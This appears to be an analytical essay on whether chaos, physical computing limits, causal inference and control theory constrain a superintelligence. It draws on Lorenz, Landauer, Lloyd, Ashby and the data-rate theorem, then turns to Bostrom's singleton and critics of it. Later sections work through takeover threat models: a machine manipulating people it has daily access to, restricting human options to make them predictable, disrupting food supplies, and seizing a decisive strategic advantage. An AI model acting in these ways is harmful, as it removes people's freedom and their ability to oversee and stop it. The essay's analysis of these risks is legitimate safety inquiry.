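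A commenter replying to AI Impacts on the forum LessWrong objects that the essay conflates two claims, since a superintelligence might not be omniscient and still have plenty of room to outperform humans. The commenter imagines an AI that imitates ten trillion unusually clever people working together at a hundred times human speed, which could not predict the pinball either. *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* likewise accepts that chaos limits such a machine but denies that this would stop it from outsmarting humanity. Expert pinball players already keep the ball away from the chaotic part of the table, so a strict limit on prediction need not mean an equally strict limit on skill.

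AI Impacts also applies the argument to brains. Single neurons and small networks of them can behave chaotically, and AI Impacts thinks this probably makes some important aspects of human behaviour unpredictable. Chaos might also make a brain much harder to copy, because a simplified model of a chaotic neuron would not be good enough. The LessWrong commenter replies that if people can do something reliably, such as survive in Antarctica, a random-number generator could replace any chaos involved. He accepts that chaos limits forecasts of one person's exact thoughts days ahead. He seems right to separate the two, since a machine could be as capable as a person without being able to predict that person.

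### Lorenz's fixed horizon

The horizon formula sets no final limit on prediction, because some finite accuracy is enough to forecast any given distance ahead. In 1969 Lorenz argued that the weather may be harder to predict than the formula implies, because small-scale errors grow faster than large-scale ones and then spread to larger scales. An error about an eddy inside a cloud soon becomes an error about the cloud, and later about the storm that contains it.

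Palmer illustrates this with a computer model that divides the atmosphere into boxes and predicts storms seven days ahead. Even with perfect observations, the model goes wrong because it treats the air inside each box as uniform. Halving the width of the boxes confines that error to smaller scales, but errors at those scales may double twice as fast. The improvement then buys only half as much time, 3.5 days, and the next halving buys 1.75. The total is

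7 × (1 + ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + …) = 14 days

If each halving adds r times as much time to the forecast horizon as the one before, and r is less than 1, the total horizon is the original divided by 1 − r. In ordinary chaos r = 1, so every halving adds the same amount and the total has no limit. When r is below 1, the limit depends strongly on its value. In the standard theory of turbulence, an eddy half as wide takes about 0.63 times as long to turn over. With r = 0.63, Palmer's seven-day model could reach about 19 days.

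On this account, perfect knowledge of the starting state would allow perfect prediction, but any error, however small, restores the limit on how far ahead prediction is possible. *The real butterfly effect*, a 2014 review, argues that Lorenz meant this by the butterfly effect, which people usually take to mean ordinary chaos.

The cap is still uncertain. Palmer points out that nobody has shown that it follows from the Navier–Stokes equations, the basic equations of fluid motion. *A generalization of Lorenz's model for the predictability of flows* reports that the main objection to Lorenz's model is that it relies on an equation for two-dimensional flow. Durran and Gingrich (2014) examined simulations of two winter storms and found that the largest initial errors were at the longest wavelengths. They suggest that large-scale errors, rather than errors that start at the smallest scales, may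 often limit forecasts of such weather. If so, better measurements of the large-scale atmosphere could still improve these forecasts.

### What computing costs

A machine that stores and processes information needs energy and space. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing one bit releases heat of at least

Q = kT ln 2

where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. At room temperature this is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so erasing a zettabyte, a billion terabytes, costs at least 23 joules. A machine with power P can therefore erase at most P/(kT ln 2) bits per second. Li (2026), in *On the Dynamics of Observation and Semantics*, uses this rate to limit what any physical agent can process. A brain running on 20 watts could erase about 7 × 10²¹ bits per second, and a one-gigawatt data centre about 3.5 × 10²⁹.

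The physicist Seth Lloyd calculated a limit on computing speed in *Ultimate physical limits to computation* (2000). A theorem of quantum mechanics limits a system with energy E to 2E/πħ elementary operations per second, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant. Lloyd used the total energy of one kilogram of matter, given by E = mc², and got 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second. Nobody expects to build a computer that reaches this limit, because its mass would have turned into radiation at hundreds of millions of degrees.

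Under Jacob Bekenstein's 1981 bound, a sphere of radius R that contains energy E can store at most 2πRE/(ħc ln 2) bits. For one kilogram within a radius of 10 cm, this is 2.6 × 10⁴² bits. Lloyd's one-kilogram, one-litre computer would hold only about 10³¹ bits, because hot radiation at that density cannot reach the bound.

The figures for brains and data centres in this comparison are rough. Estimates of the brain's computing power vary by several powers of ten, and an operation on a computer chip involves many of Lloyd's elementary operations. The hypothetical data centre uses a gigawatt of power, performs 10¹² operations per joule and stores an exabyte.

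| | Operations per second | Bits stored |
|---|---|---|
| Human brain | About 10¹⁵ | About 10¹⁵ |
| One-gigawatt data centre | About 10²¹ | About 10¹⁹ |
| Limit for one kilogram of matter | 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ (Lloyd) | 2.6 × 10⁴² (Bekenstein, 10 cm radius) |

On these figures, Lloyd's limit for one kilogram of matter is more than 10³⁵ times the brain's speed and more than 10²⁹ times the data centre's, although the data centre weighs far more than a kilogram. Bekenstein's bound is about 10²⁷ times the brain's storage and 10²³ times the data centre's.

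Landauer's limit is much closer. If each operation on a chip erases about a thousand bits, chips that perform 10¹² operations per joule use about 350,000 times the minimum energy. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, says that computing power per dollar has grown by about 1.5 times a year for six decades. If energy efficiency improved at the same rate, it would reach Landauer's limit in a little over 30 years. Engineers might then go further with reversible computing, which lowers the minimum energy per operation by erasing as few bits as possible.

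Any machine has finite memory and computing power, as the sceptic says, but these limits are too high to keep a machine near the human level. We also can't tell from them how much more intelligent the extra computing power would make a machine. In a game with 30 possible moves at each turn, multiplying a machine's computing power by 10³⁵ would extend an exhaustive search by only about 24 turns, so the machine would need to search more cleverly to do much better.

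### What watching cannot reveal

More data and faster computers may still leave a machine unsure what causes what. Suppose a machine has records from thousands of lakes. In 40% of them, the water has algae and the fish are scarce. In another 40%, it has neither problem. In 10% it has only algae, and in the last 10% only scarce fish. At least three explanations fit:

- Algae harm the fish. Half of the lakes have algae, and fish are scarce in 80% of those lakes but only 20% of the others.
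- Scarce fish let algae grow. Fish are scarce in half of the lakes, and algae grow in 80% of those lakes but only 20% of the others.
- Something else, such as warm water, causes both.

All three explanations can produce the same percentages, so more records of the same kind would only give more precise estimates of those percentages. The explanations differ in what would happen if someone removed the algae. Fish would be scarce in only 20% of the lakes if algae harm them, but still scarce in 50% under the other two explanations.

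The computer scientist Judea Pearl developed a mathematical theory of when data can answer questions about cause and effect. Data collected without intervening is sometimes enough. For example, two causes that independently affect the same outcome leave a different pattern from a chain in which one thing causes the next. Knowing what happened first can also rule out some explanations, though a hidden common cause may remain possible. In *Universal Limits on Intelligence*, an essay on a personal blog, Raye imagines sealing a superintelligence in a room with all the data people have ever collected. It could still answer some questions only by leaving the room and intervening.

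The limit also affects machines that learn by watching others act. Genewein and colleagues note that recordings of others' actions can lack the causal information needed to learn to make decisions. For example, a dam keeper might open a gate whenever a gauge shows high water. A machine that watches the keeper but cannot see the gauge learns to associate an open gate with high water. If it later opens the gate itself, it may wrongly conclude that the water is high.

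Human researchers face the same limit and deal with it by running experiments, so it applies most strongly to a mind that can only read. A machine with access to lakes, laboratories or willing assistants could find out what causes what, but it would have to wait for the experiments to finish.

### The limits in *From AGI to ASI*

Genewein and colleagues state that superintelligence would be neither omniscient nor omnipotent, and they give a table of fundamental limits. In condensed form, it reads:

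| Limit | What it restricts |
|---|---|
| Fundamental physics | The speed of signals, the energy cost of erasing information, the speed of computation and the amount of information in a finite space |
| Real time | Experiments on things that nobody can simulate precisely enough, such as organisms, economies and the weather |
| Physical manipulation | Which arrangements of matter are achievable with finite space and energy, and how quickly anyone can build them |
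| Ignorance, observability and controllability | Prediction and control, because knowledge is incomplete and measurements have finite precision |
| Complexity theory | Problems whose hardest cases need impractical amounts of computing |
| Logic | Questions that no program can settle, such as whether an arbitrary program will ever stop |

They add that approximate solutions often work well on problems whose hardest cases are out of reach. They also warn that it is hard to tell from the table whether a superintelligence could achieve a particular feat, such as curing ageing or simulating a whole human brain, because that depends on how much precision, computing and experiment the feat requires.

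Genewein and colleagues count a system as superintelligent if, on virtually any task, it reliably outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on the task for ten years with 2010 technology. A system could meet this standard without breaking any limit in the table. They think AI is unlikely to level off at or near human intelligence, at least if we count large groups of AI systems working together.

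### How far machines can forecast the weather

Weather forecasting is useful for comparing actual performance with a limit, because forecasters can check their predictions every day and physicists have estimated how far ahead anyone could predict the weather. Since the early 2020s, AI models have outperformed the best physics-based models on many common measures while using far less computing. They learn from about 40 years of past weather that scientists have reconstructed from observations. They typically predict the state of the atmosphere 6 to 24 hours ahead, and each prediction then becomes the input for the next, which extends the forecast.

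Meteorologists often score a forecast by how well its predicted departures from normal weather correlate with the actual ones, and consider a score of 0.6 or more useful. By this measure, Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* that their AI model's forecasts were useful for 9.1 days and those of Pangu-Weather, an established model, for 9.3 days.

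This success overturned an earlier estimate that learning to forecast from data alone would take about 10³⁰ years of records. The estimate applied only to searching the records for a past day that closely matched the present one, though people had taken it as a limit on all forecasting from data. Li explains that such methods struggle in general because detailed observations almost never repeat, so a learner has to group them into broader categories that do. Neural networks can instead learn a general rule for how the weather changes and apply what they learn from one region to another.

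AI models also seem to lack Lorenz's fast-growing errors. Palmer describes an experiment in which Tobias Selz and George Craig made the initial errors a thousand times smaller. The remaining errors grew rapidly in physics-based models but not in Pangu-Weather. Hassanzadeh and colleagues trace the difference to training data that leave out small and fast processes. Pangu-Weather comes in separate versions that predict 1, 3, 6 or 24 hours at a time. When the team ran the one-hour version continuously, the growth of small errors was much closer to that in physics-based models, but the forecasts were useful for only 2.0 days.

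The team reached its explanation through experiments on a simple mathematical system in which 8 slow variables interact with 256 fast ones. Networks given only the slow variables, at wide intervals, predicted them about seven times more accurately than networks given every variable at every step. The networks given less information had learned the average effect of the fast variables and so avoided the errors that come with tracking them. This weakens any argument that a machine must predict badly because its model leaves most things out. The omissions may matter more for unprecedented weather, which AI models often fail to forecast.

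Vonich and Hakim forecast the weather further ahead, but only with hindsight. They used GraphCast, an AI weather model from Google DeepMind, to make forecasts starting twice a day throughout 2020. They compared each forecast with the weather that followed, adjusted the starting state to reduce the error, and repeated this many times. The adjustments were about as large as the usual errors in estimates of the atmosphere. On average they reduced the error at ten days by 86%, and all 732 forecasts improved by at least 77%. In a set of 61 forecasts adjusted over a 32-day window, useful skill lasted 27.5 days. A forecast 15 days ahead was about as accurate as an ordinary one 5 days ahead.

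Vonich and Hakim conclude that the large-scale atmosphere is probably predictable for at least 27.5 days, and that fast small-scale errors may have little effect on it. Their result does not establish this, because those 27.5 days fall within the period they used to adjust the starting states. They could change roughly ten million numbers for each forecast. If small disturbances had changed the weather, the same procedure might have found a different starting state that matched the changed weather. They reply that the weather sequence they had to match contains about 60 times as many numbers as they could adjust, and that the average adjustments make physical sense.

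To check, they gave the adjusted starting states to Pangu-Weather. At four days, the adjustments reduced its error by 21%, compared with 62% for GraphCast. Much of the gain therefore seems to come from compensating for GraphCast's own mistakes, although Pangu-Weather could use only part of the adjusted information. They say nobody yet knows how to find such starting states in advance. Until someone does, no machine can use this method to forecast 27.5 days ahead.

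More conventional estimates give a nearer limit. Vonich and Hakim cite a study which found that reducing today's initial errors tenfold would extend useful forecasts outside the tropics to about 15 days. Other studies measure how long two nearly identical simulations take to lose all resemblance, which gives limits of about 17 days outside the tropics and more than 20 within them. If these estimates are right, a perfect forecaster could predict daily weather perhaps twice as far ahead as present AI models. That improvement would be valuable, but far smaller than the gap between present computers and Lloyd's limit.

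### Machines against human forecasters

Nobody has a comparable estimate of the limit for politics, economics and other human affairs. Forecasters who give probabilities often use the Brier score, which is the square of the difference between the probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. Suppose that, given everything anyone could find out, an event has a 70% chance of happening. The best possible forecast is then 70%, which scores 0.21 on average. A forecast of 60% scores 0.22 on average, and someone who knows nothing and says 50% scores 0.25. The 60% forecast therefore achieves three-quarters of the possible improvement over the 50% guess.

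If careful research could raise the probability to 99%, the best average score would be about 0.01, while someone who still said 60% would score about 0.16. A superintelligence could outperform people by much more on questions like this, where the relevant information exists but people have missed it.

News reports in September 2026 said that an AI system had become the first to win a seasonal Metaculus Cup, a tournament in which people and AI systems forecast the same real events. A win shows that the system outscored its human rivals on those questions, but not how close it came to the best possible score. A single tournament is also a noisy test. If every question had a true probability of 70%, a perfect forecaster would need about 340 independent questions for its lead over someone who always said 60% to reach twice the lead's standard error.

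## How much control limited knowledge allows

A machine that forecasts badly may control things well. A thermostat keeps a room at 20 degrees all winter without forecasting the weather, because it measures the temperature and corrects it. The sceptical argument goes from limited knowledge to limited power, so it depends on a premise about how much a controller has to know. Engineers and physicists have proved several theorems about this, which only partly support the argument.

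*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. Among other things, this requires a continual loop of sensing, deciding and intervening, and enough different ways to respond to obstacles.

### Responses to match the disturbances

In the 1950s W. Ross Ashby, an English psychiatrist who studied regulation in machines and living things, worked out how many responses a regulator needs. Suppose that between one and four units of water flow into a reservoir each day, and its keeper can set a gate to release between one and four units. The table gives the day's change in the amount of water stored:

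| Inflow | Release 1 | Release 2 | Release 3 | Release 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −1 | −2 | −3 |
| 2 | +1 | 0 | −1 | −2 |
| 3 | +2 | +1 | 0 | −1 |
| 4 | +3 | +2 | +1 | 0 |

With all four settings, the keeper can match every inflow and keep the reservoir steady. If only settings 1 and 3 work, the keeper has to accept at least two different outcomes, such as no change on some days and a rise of one unit on others. No column contains the same number twice, so each setting can cancel only one inflow.

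Ashby's law of requisite variety generalises the example. Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Variety*, an entry in an online encyclopedia, gives it as

V(E) ≥ V(D) − V(R) − K

Here V(D) is the variety of the disturbances, V(R) the variety of the responses, and V(E) the variety left in the outcome the regulator is meant to keep steady. Variety is the logarithm of the number of possibilities, so four inflows have a variety of 2 bits and two gate settings have 1 bit, which leaves at least 1 bit in the outcome. K is buffering, which reduces variety before the regulator acts. If a lake upstream smoothed the flow so that only two inflows reached the dam, K would be 1 bit, and two well-chosen gate settings would be enough to keep the outcome steady.

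The keeper must also know the inflow. If a gauge shows only whether the inflow is above two units, four settings are no better than two. A shorter entry on the same site, *Law of Requisite Variety*, gives a second reading of the law, in which the available information limits how much appropriate selection anyone can perform. Ashby's *Requisite Variety and Its Implications for the Control of Complex Systems* (1958) relates the law to a theorem by Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, about how much error a correction channel can remove.

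A regulator needs separate responses only for disturbances that call for them, which may be a tiny fraction of all the ways the world can vary. A thermostat turns on the heat whether the room is cooling because of a cold night, an open window or a departing guest, and the room stays warm. A sceptic might object that the world can be in vastly more states than any machine has responses, but this objection relies on the law's assumption that one response to two different disturbances leads to two different results, which is often false.

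### One bit observed, at most one bit removed

Touchette and Lloyd (2000), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, measured how much looking is worth. (Seth Lloyd is also the physicist who calculated the speed limit for a one-kilogram computer.) They describe disorder by entropy, which is the uncertainty about a system's state in bits, and they compare a controller that acts without looking with one that looks first. Their bound is

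ΔH_closed ≤ ΔH_open + I

A controller with feedback can remove at most ΔH_open + I of entropy from a system. ΔH_open is the most that the same actions could remove without observing the system, and I is the information that the controller has gathered about it. Each bit of information therefore lets the controller remove at most one extra bit of entropy. *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems* (2004) gives a second proof of this limit and specifies that ΔH_open is the maximum over every possible starting distribution.

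The simplest example is a system with two states, like a coin under a cup, and a controller that can either switch the state or leave it alone. If heads and tails are equally likely, the uncertainty is 1 bit, and turning the coin over without looking leaves it at 1 bit. A controller that looks first gains 1 bit of information and can use it to guarantee heads, which removes the 1 bit of uncertainty. If its sensor is wrong 10% of the time, looking provides 0.53 bits of information, and the coin ends up heads 90% of the time, which leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty.

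The bound supports the sceptic's inference from limited knowledge to limited power, since no amount of intelligence lets a controller remove more disorder than its observations and available actions allow. However, ΔH_open, the reduction in disorder possible without observation, can be large. Touchette and Lloyd mention the hand brake, which works without measuring anything. A machine could also flood a valley without knowing where each house stands. Ignorance restricts delicate work far more than it restricts force, so a superintelligence's blind spots might not make it harmless.

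Entropy also doesn't measure whether a system is in the state its controller wants, which is part of what people mean by control. A reservoir that is reliably empty has very low entropy, even if its keeper wants it full. Touchette and Lloyd describe the ability to limit entropy as a prerequisite for control.

### The data-rate theorem

When errors keep growing, a controller has to keep looking. Nair and Evans (2005), in *Stabilizability of stochastic linear systems with finite feedback data rates*, studied how little information per step a controller can receive before no method of coding and control can keep a system stable. Sekhar Tatikonda and Sanjoy Mitter proved other general versions of the answer, now called the data-rate theorem. For linear systems, as *Invariance Properties of Controlled Stochastic Nonlinear Systems under Information Constraints* (2019) summarises it, the minimum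 rate is the sum of the logarithms of the factors by which the unstable parts grow:

R_min = Σ log₂ |λᵢ|, over every growth factor λᵢ larger than 1 in size

If an error quadruples at each step, a controller needs at least log₂ 4, or 2, bits of information per step to keep it bounded. Suppose the controller knows only that the error lies somewhere in a band of width w. A one-bit message can identify which half of the band contains the error, which narrows the band to w/2. The error then quadruples, and the band widens to 2w. The controller can shift the band towards zero, but this does not narrow it. At one bit per step, the band is 1,024 times as wide after ten steps. A 2-bit message can identify which quarter of the band contains the error, which offsets the growth. Extra computing power would not help, because the controller learns where the error is only from the messages.

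Real systems also suffer new disturbances. Suppose each step adds one of up to 1 cm in either direction, and the controller divides the band into M equal parts and receives a message about which part the error is in. If the largest possible error was C, it becomes (4/M)C + 1. Starting from 10 cm, this gives:

| Possible messages per step | Bits per step | Largest possible error after 10 steps | In the long run |
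|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 113 m | Grows without limit |
| 4 | 2 | 20 cm | Grows without limit |
| 5 | 2.32 | 5.5 cm | 5 cm |
| 8 | 3 | 2 cm | 2 cm |

Exactly 2 bits is not enough once there are disturbances. Kostina, Peres and colleagues (2018) prove in *Exact minimum number of bits to stabilize a linear system* that, with a fixed number of messages and a growth factor of a, the controller needs one more message than the whole-number part of a, or five here. If the number of messages can vary from step to step, any average above 2 bits is enough.

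Their method also copes with disturbances of unlimited size, as long as very large ones are rare enough. Any fixed band would eventually fail because a disturbance would push the error outside it. The controller therefore uses an occasional message to check whether the error is still inside the band. If it is not, the controller stops pushing and searches exponentially growing bands until it finds the error, then returns to normal. This lets it recover from disturbances it could not have predicted. *Stabilizing a system with an unbounded random gain using only a finite number of bits* (2018) goes further and stabilises a system whose growth factor is itself random.

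The required rates are often low. In the pinball example, atomic precision at the start gave the player only about 12 bounces. If each bounce multiplied the error by five, a player who could nudge the ball between bounces would need only a little more than 2.3 bits of observation per bounce to keep control indefinitely. Controlling the weather would require more, because the rates for every kind of growing error add up. But if ten million independent errors each doubled every three days, the total would be about 3.3 million bits a day, or less than half a megabyte. This is a rough illustration, because the atmosphere is not linear and its small-scale errors grow much faster. Even so, finding ways to push enough air in enough places might well be harder than collecting the observations.

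### Small pushes in a chaotic system

Sensitivity to small changes makes a chaotic system hard to predict, but it also means that a small push, at the right moment, can have a large effect. In 1990 Edward Ott, Celso Grebogi and James Yorke published a method that uses this. Touchette and Lloyd tested it on the logistic map, a standard example of chaos in which each value determines the next:

xₙ₊₁ = r xₙ (1 − xₙ)

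They set r to 3.7825. One value, about 0.7356, then reproduces itself exactly, but it is unstable, and a small deviation from it grows by a factor of about 1.78 at each step. The method works like this:

1. Wait until x wanders into a narrow region around the target, here between 0.725 and 0.745.
2. Measure the deviation from the target.
3. Change r for the next step by seven times that deviation.
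4. Repeat for as long as x stays in the region.

Near the target, each correction shrinks the deviation to about 42% of its size and reverses its sign. Over five steps, a deviation of 0.001 falls to about 0.00001, whereas without control it would grow to about 0.018. This never requires changing r by more than 2%. The controller only has to predict what its correction will do before the next measurement, not where x would have gone over the next hundred steps.

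In the simulation, control started at step 50 and held x near the target. When Touchette and Lloyd switched it off at step 150, the instability returned at once. The sensor's precision determined how tightly the controller could hold x. By their bound, the controller could not confine x to an interval narrower than about 1.5 times the smallest interval the sensor could distinguish. In about 10,000 simulated trajectories, a sensor that rounded its readings came close to that limit, while one with random noise did noticeably worse.

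This method holds a system near a state that it already visits on its own. The logistic map has only one variable, so it soon comes close to the target, but a system with thousands of variables might take far too long. Engineers have other methods for larger systems. For example, *Information-theoretic formulation of dynamical systems* (2021) uses information theory to reduce drag in a turbulent flow by controlling the flow at the wall.

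### Whether chaotic systems are steerable

Commenters on the LessWrong copy of AI Impacts' essay argued over the same point. One suggested calling chaotic systems "steerable", arguing that anyone who can influence such a system even slightly could largely control it as far ahead as they like, given some finite precision of measurement and modelling. Another objected that no agent can control more than it can predict.

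The objection is right only about the short term. A controller has to predict the effect of each push until its next measurement, and measuring more often makes that easier. The claim about weak pushes also needs qualification. Suppose an error grows fourfold at each step and the controller can then reduce it by at most 6 cm. An error of 2 cm grows to 8 cm, and the controller can return it to 2 cm. An error of 2.1 cm grows to 8.4 cm, and the controller can return it only to 2.4 cm. Even with the largest push each time, the error is 3.6 cm after the next step and 8.4 cm after the one following, and it keeps growing. A weak push is enough only if the controller catches every error early and no disturbance is much stronger than the push.

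The main counter-reply came from one commenter, who argued that steering needs continual sensing and access. If the controller loses contact with a chaotic system, the system stops doing what the controller wanted. For example, an uncorrected error of 1 mm that grows fourfold at each step reaches about a metre after five steps.

The same commenter added that a much less intelligent opponent can cancel an agent's interference by checking and correcting more often, and can make itself unpredictable by making decisions at random. To have a lasting effect without staying in contact, the interfering agent would have to leave behind something that repairs itself and keeps steering towards the goal, in effect another agent.

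AI Impacts suggested that people's unpredictability might make them harder for a superintelligence to manipulate. A reader answered that ordinary manipulators already succeed without superhuman predictions. In reply, the commenter who had stressed continual access suggested that if the influence had to be constantly renewed, a retreat in the countryside might clear someone's mind of it. That would protect people somewhat from a machine with occasional access to them, but much less from one they consult every day.

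### Making the surroundings simpler

An agent that finds its surroundings unpredictable can also change them. The buffering term K in Ashby's law represents this option. Farmers build greenhouses so they do not have to forecast frost, and railway engineers lay tracks so a driver does not have to steer. One LessWrong commenter pointed out that a machine asked to solve a problem could look for plans that do not depend on predicting anything unpredictable.

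A machine can sometimes reduce its need for prediction by changing its circumstances, which weakens the argument from chaos because that argument takes the hard-to-predict system as given. A machine that cannot foresee next month's weather could still grow food indoors. The same approach could be applied to people. A prison governor cannot predict what each prisoner will think tomorrow, but locked doors mean that most of those thoughts make little difference to what happens. If human unpredictability got in the way of a machine's goal, the machine would have an instrumental reason to reduce people's options.

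Simplifying an environment takes resources and knowledge, and it isn't always possible. A greenhouse needs materials, energy and maintenance, and its builder has to understand frost well enough to keep it out. No one can enclose the whole atmosphere this way. A machine that had to simplify other people's surroundings would first have to overcome anyone who objected.

### What is left of omnipotence

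The laws of physics and Wolpert's theorem on control already rule out omnipotence in the logical sense. Touchette and Lloyd's bound doesn't strengthen the case against omnipotence, because a being with an action that produced the desired outcome from every starting point would never need to observe which one it was starting from.

A machine with limited knowledge cannot reliably achieve some outcomes that physics allows, because it cannot observe enough, often enough. In the example with disturbances of 1 cm, even unlimited observation before each step could not guarantee an error below 1 cm, because the latest disturbance arrives after the controller has acted. The machine's power therefore has a ceiling. But better sensors, faster corrections and stronger pushes would all extend what it could do, and no theorem here puts that ceiling near the human level.

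Whether an agent prevails over its opponents depends on how much it knows relative to them, because their knowledge is limited too. One LessWrong commenter imagined a ruthless genius in sole charge of a ward whose patients could not understand his plans. His power would not be unlimited, but the patients could not stop him. The commenter argued that clever people usually fail to dominate others because people of similar intelligence stop them.

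An opponent can also win by breaking someone else's control, which may take very little knowledge. Suppose a defender receives 3 bits per step about an error that grows fourfold each step, which is above the minimum of 2. If an attacker blocks every second message, the average falls to 1.5 bits and the defender loses control, although the attacker has predicted nothing. Kostina and colleagues show that control can survive the loss of a small fraction of messages, but half is too many. Similarly, Chin and colleagues argue that people could lose control of things they care about, such as the food supply, because AI systems disrupted those things, even if no AI system gained control of them.

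The same weakness could help people. A superintelligence would depend on sensors, communications and power supplies, and opponents who could cut these off would not need to match its intelligence. A sceptic can also argue from Ashby's law that eight billion people can do more different things than one machine could respond to. This argument has force only where those differences affect the machine's goal and people can act on them in time, and the machine might increase its range of responses by running more copies of itself. To conclude from limited knowledge that a superintelligence could not prevail, the sceptic would have to show that people could disrupt its control more easily than it could disrupt theirs.

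## One agent or many

A superintelligence's strongest opponents might be other superintelligences. Whether it would face any such rivals depends on how power concentrates or spreads, and neither of the sceptic's premises is about that.

### Bostrom's case for a singleton

In 2005 Bostrom proposed the "singleton hypothesis", that intelligent life from Earth will eventually form a singleton. He called it an open question but thought it more likely true than not. He pointed to a long trend towards larger units, from hunter-gatherer bands through chiefdoms and city-states to nation states and regional alliances. The trend alone is weak evidence, because large units also break up, as most empires have.

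Bostrom also expects some technologies to make central control easier, including surveillance, reliable lie detection, mind control and AI. If these technologies let a singleton stop every challenge from within, it might last for ever. Cryptography could make central control harder by hiding information from a central power. People might want a singleton because a single authority could prevent arms races and a wasteful rush to colonise space. Bostrom notes that the League of Nations and the United Nations both grew out of world wars.

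The reason most relevant to AI is that an early lead can compound. An agency that made a breakthrough could use its lead to stop others from catching up. The faster progress is, the larger the advantage a lead gives. Suppose two projects follow the same path six months apart. If their computing power doubles every six months, the leader always has twice as much as its rival. If it doubles every week, six months allow 26 doublings, and the leader has about 67 million times as much.

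This example assumes that the rival cannot copy the leader or steal its work. Takahashi (2023), in *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence*, the English version of a 2018 paper, assumes instead that inventions spread and that temporary imbalances of power even out. He also defines a decisive strategic advantage as having an effective answer to every possible move by an opponent, which is a high standard. Many prediction problems need exponentially more computing as they grow, so a leader with far more computing may be able to predict only slightly further ahead. In the earlier game with 30 possible moves at each turn, the leader could search only about five turns further ahead.

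Takahashi still thinks a singleton could arise by luck. If chance gives one agent a nearly decisive advantage, it may make that advantage permanent before the others catch up. He describes four possible outcomes:

| Scenario | What happens | What would lead to it |
|---|---|---|
| Singleton | One agent gains a decisive strategic advantage | It takes control of most computing resources, or keeps rebuilding its own hardware so that its lead grows exponentially |
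| Multipolar | Such an advantage is possible, but nobody gains it | Treaties, politics, rivalry or deliberate design hold agents back |
| Ecosystem | Many agents depend on one another, and none can gain such an advantage | Agents become autonomous, but their improvement levels off too early |
| Upper bound | Machines stay below the human level and need human instructions | Engineers cannot make machines versatile enough at a realistic cost |

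The path taken depends on six constraints. Two are whether the agent can act autonomously and whether it can improve its own structure. Two concern hardware, namely the energy that computing needs and the time it takes to develop and test new components. The last two are the difficulty of making better predictions than rivals and the speed of light. A singleton would have to overcome or avoid all six. The ecosystem is not obviously safer for people. Takahashi expects them to depend on it too heavily to shut it down, as they already depend on power grids.

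### How far apart a mind's parts can be

Takahashi thinks the speed of light may be among the hardest of these constraints to avoid. Light travels about 30 cm in a nanosecond, and no known signal is faster. The table applies this limit to a processor that runs at three billion cycles per second and to a mind that thinks a million times faster than a person.

| Distance | Time for light to travel one way | Processor cycles in that time | Equivalent wait for a person |
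|---|---|---|---|
| 30 cm | 1 nanosecond | 3 | 1 millisecond |
| Halfway round the Earth | 67 milliseconds | 200 million | 19 hours |
| Earth to Sun | 8.3 minutes | 1.5 trillion | 16 years |

Optical fibre carries light about a third more slowly, so a real message takes around 100 milliseconds to travel halfway round the Earth.

Each part of a widely spread mind therefore has to act locally, using old information about the other parts. Suppose a machine on one side of the Earth controls equipment on the other, and an error in the equipment doubles every 10 milliseconds. News of the error takes 67 milliseconds to arrive, and the correction takes another 67. By then, the error has grown about 10,000-fold. A controller beside the equipment could correct it much sooner.

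Local controllers can make conflicting decisions. Suppose two sites on opposite sides of the Earth share a reserve of 10 units of electricity, and each receives a request for 8 units that it must answer within 10 milliseconds. If both accept, they have promised 16 units. If each waits to consult the other, both miss the deadline. They could agree in advance to promise at most 5 units each, but then both would refuse, although the reserve could have met one request.

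Takahashi connects this problem to two theorems about computer networks. According to Brewer's theorem, a network that stores copies of the same information at several sites cannot guarantee both consistent copies and an answer to every request when connections fail. The other theorem shows that one failed machine can prevent a group from reaching agreement within any guaranteed time. Engineers usually deal with both problems by waiting for the fault to clear. In a contest, waiting may be a disadvantage, so adding distant copies does not increase a mind's power indefinitely.

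The delay does not give the distant parts different aims. In the eighteenth century, British officials in India waited months for instructions from London. They often acted against London's wishes, both because their news was old and because they had their own careers and fortunes to pursue. Copies of a single machine could all have the same goal and a plan for emergencies, and could settle their differences when messages arrived. They could therefore obey one authority even though the delay prevents them from being one tightly connected mind.

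### The argument that a singleton would break apart

In *God Hates Singletons*, the essay that Palladium published in December 2023, Wolf Tivy argues that no such authority could last. He grants for the sake of argument that machines might improve themselves until they far surpass civilisation. He denies that power and thought can be fully unified in a single stable agent. His reasoning can be set out in five steps:

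1. An agent that succeeds in changing the world makes its own concepts obsolete. Tivy's example is American liberty, which he thinks was a clearer idea in the eighteenth century than it is now. The agent has to revise its values, so they cannot be stable.
2. A large agent needs specialised parts, and it may also need to build rival systems to find out which works best. These parts compete for resources, even if they agree on ultimate values.
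3. Parts of an organisation cooperate mainly against outside resistance. A singleton has no outside rival, so its parts turn on one another.
4. Mathematical limits on self-reference suggest that no design can prevent this.
5. A would-be singleton therefore loses both its unity and its values.

The first step extends the problem of the salmon machine, whose goal became unclear when it learned that the river had two populations. But a machine can change its goal without splitting, just as a country can rewrite its constitution and still have one government. It can revise the goal at one site and send the revision to all the others. Changing concepts would divide the machine only if its parts revised their goals differently and then acted on the differences.

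Tivy illustrates the second step with intelligence agencies, branches of the military, profitable industries and powerful cities. People in these organisations have their own ambitions, which parts of a machine need not have. Suppose a forecasting unit and a turbine unit at the dam share ten computer chips. If both units have the same information and judge every plan by how much electricity the whole dam would produce, they will choose the same division of the chips. If the designers reward the forecasting unit for accurate forecasts alone, it will try to take all ten. The second step is therefore a good objection to a singleton whose parts learn separate goals, which might well happen if designers train each part on its own task.

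The claim about rivals also generalises from human politics. Factions may well fight once they have no common enemy, but their ability to do so depends on their weapons and on who is watching them. Bostrom's singleton could use surveillance to stop a rebellion early. Conflict among its members would not matter as long as no faction could threaten the highest authority. Tivy would need to show that such conflict always comes to threaten that authority. Even then, a singleton might rule for a very long time before it collapsed.

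Despite his conclusion, Tivy still thinks that successful general AI would cause human extinction. He expects the minds that replaced us to go on competing.

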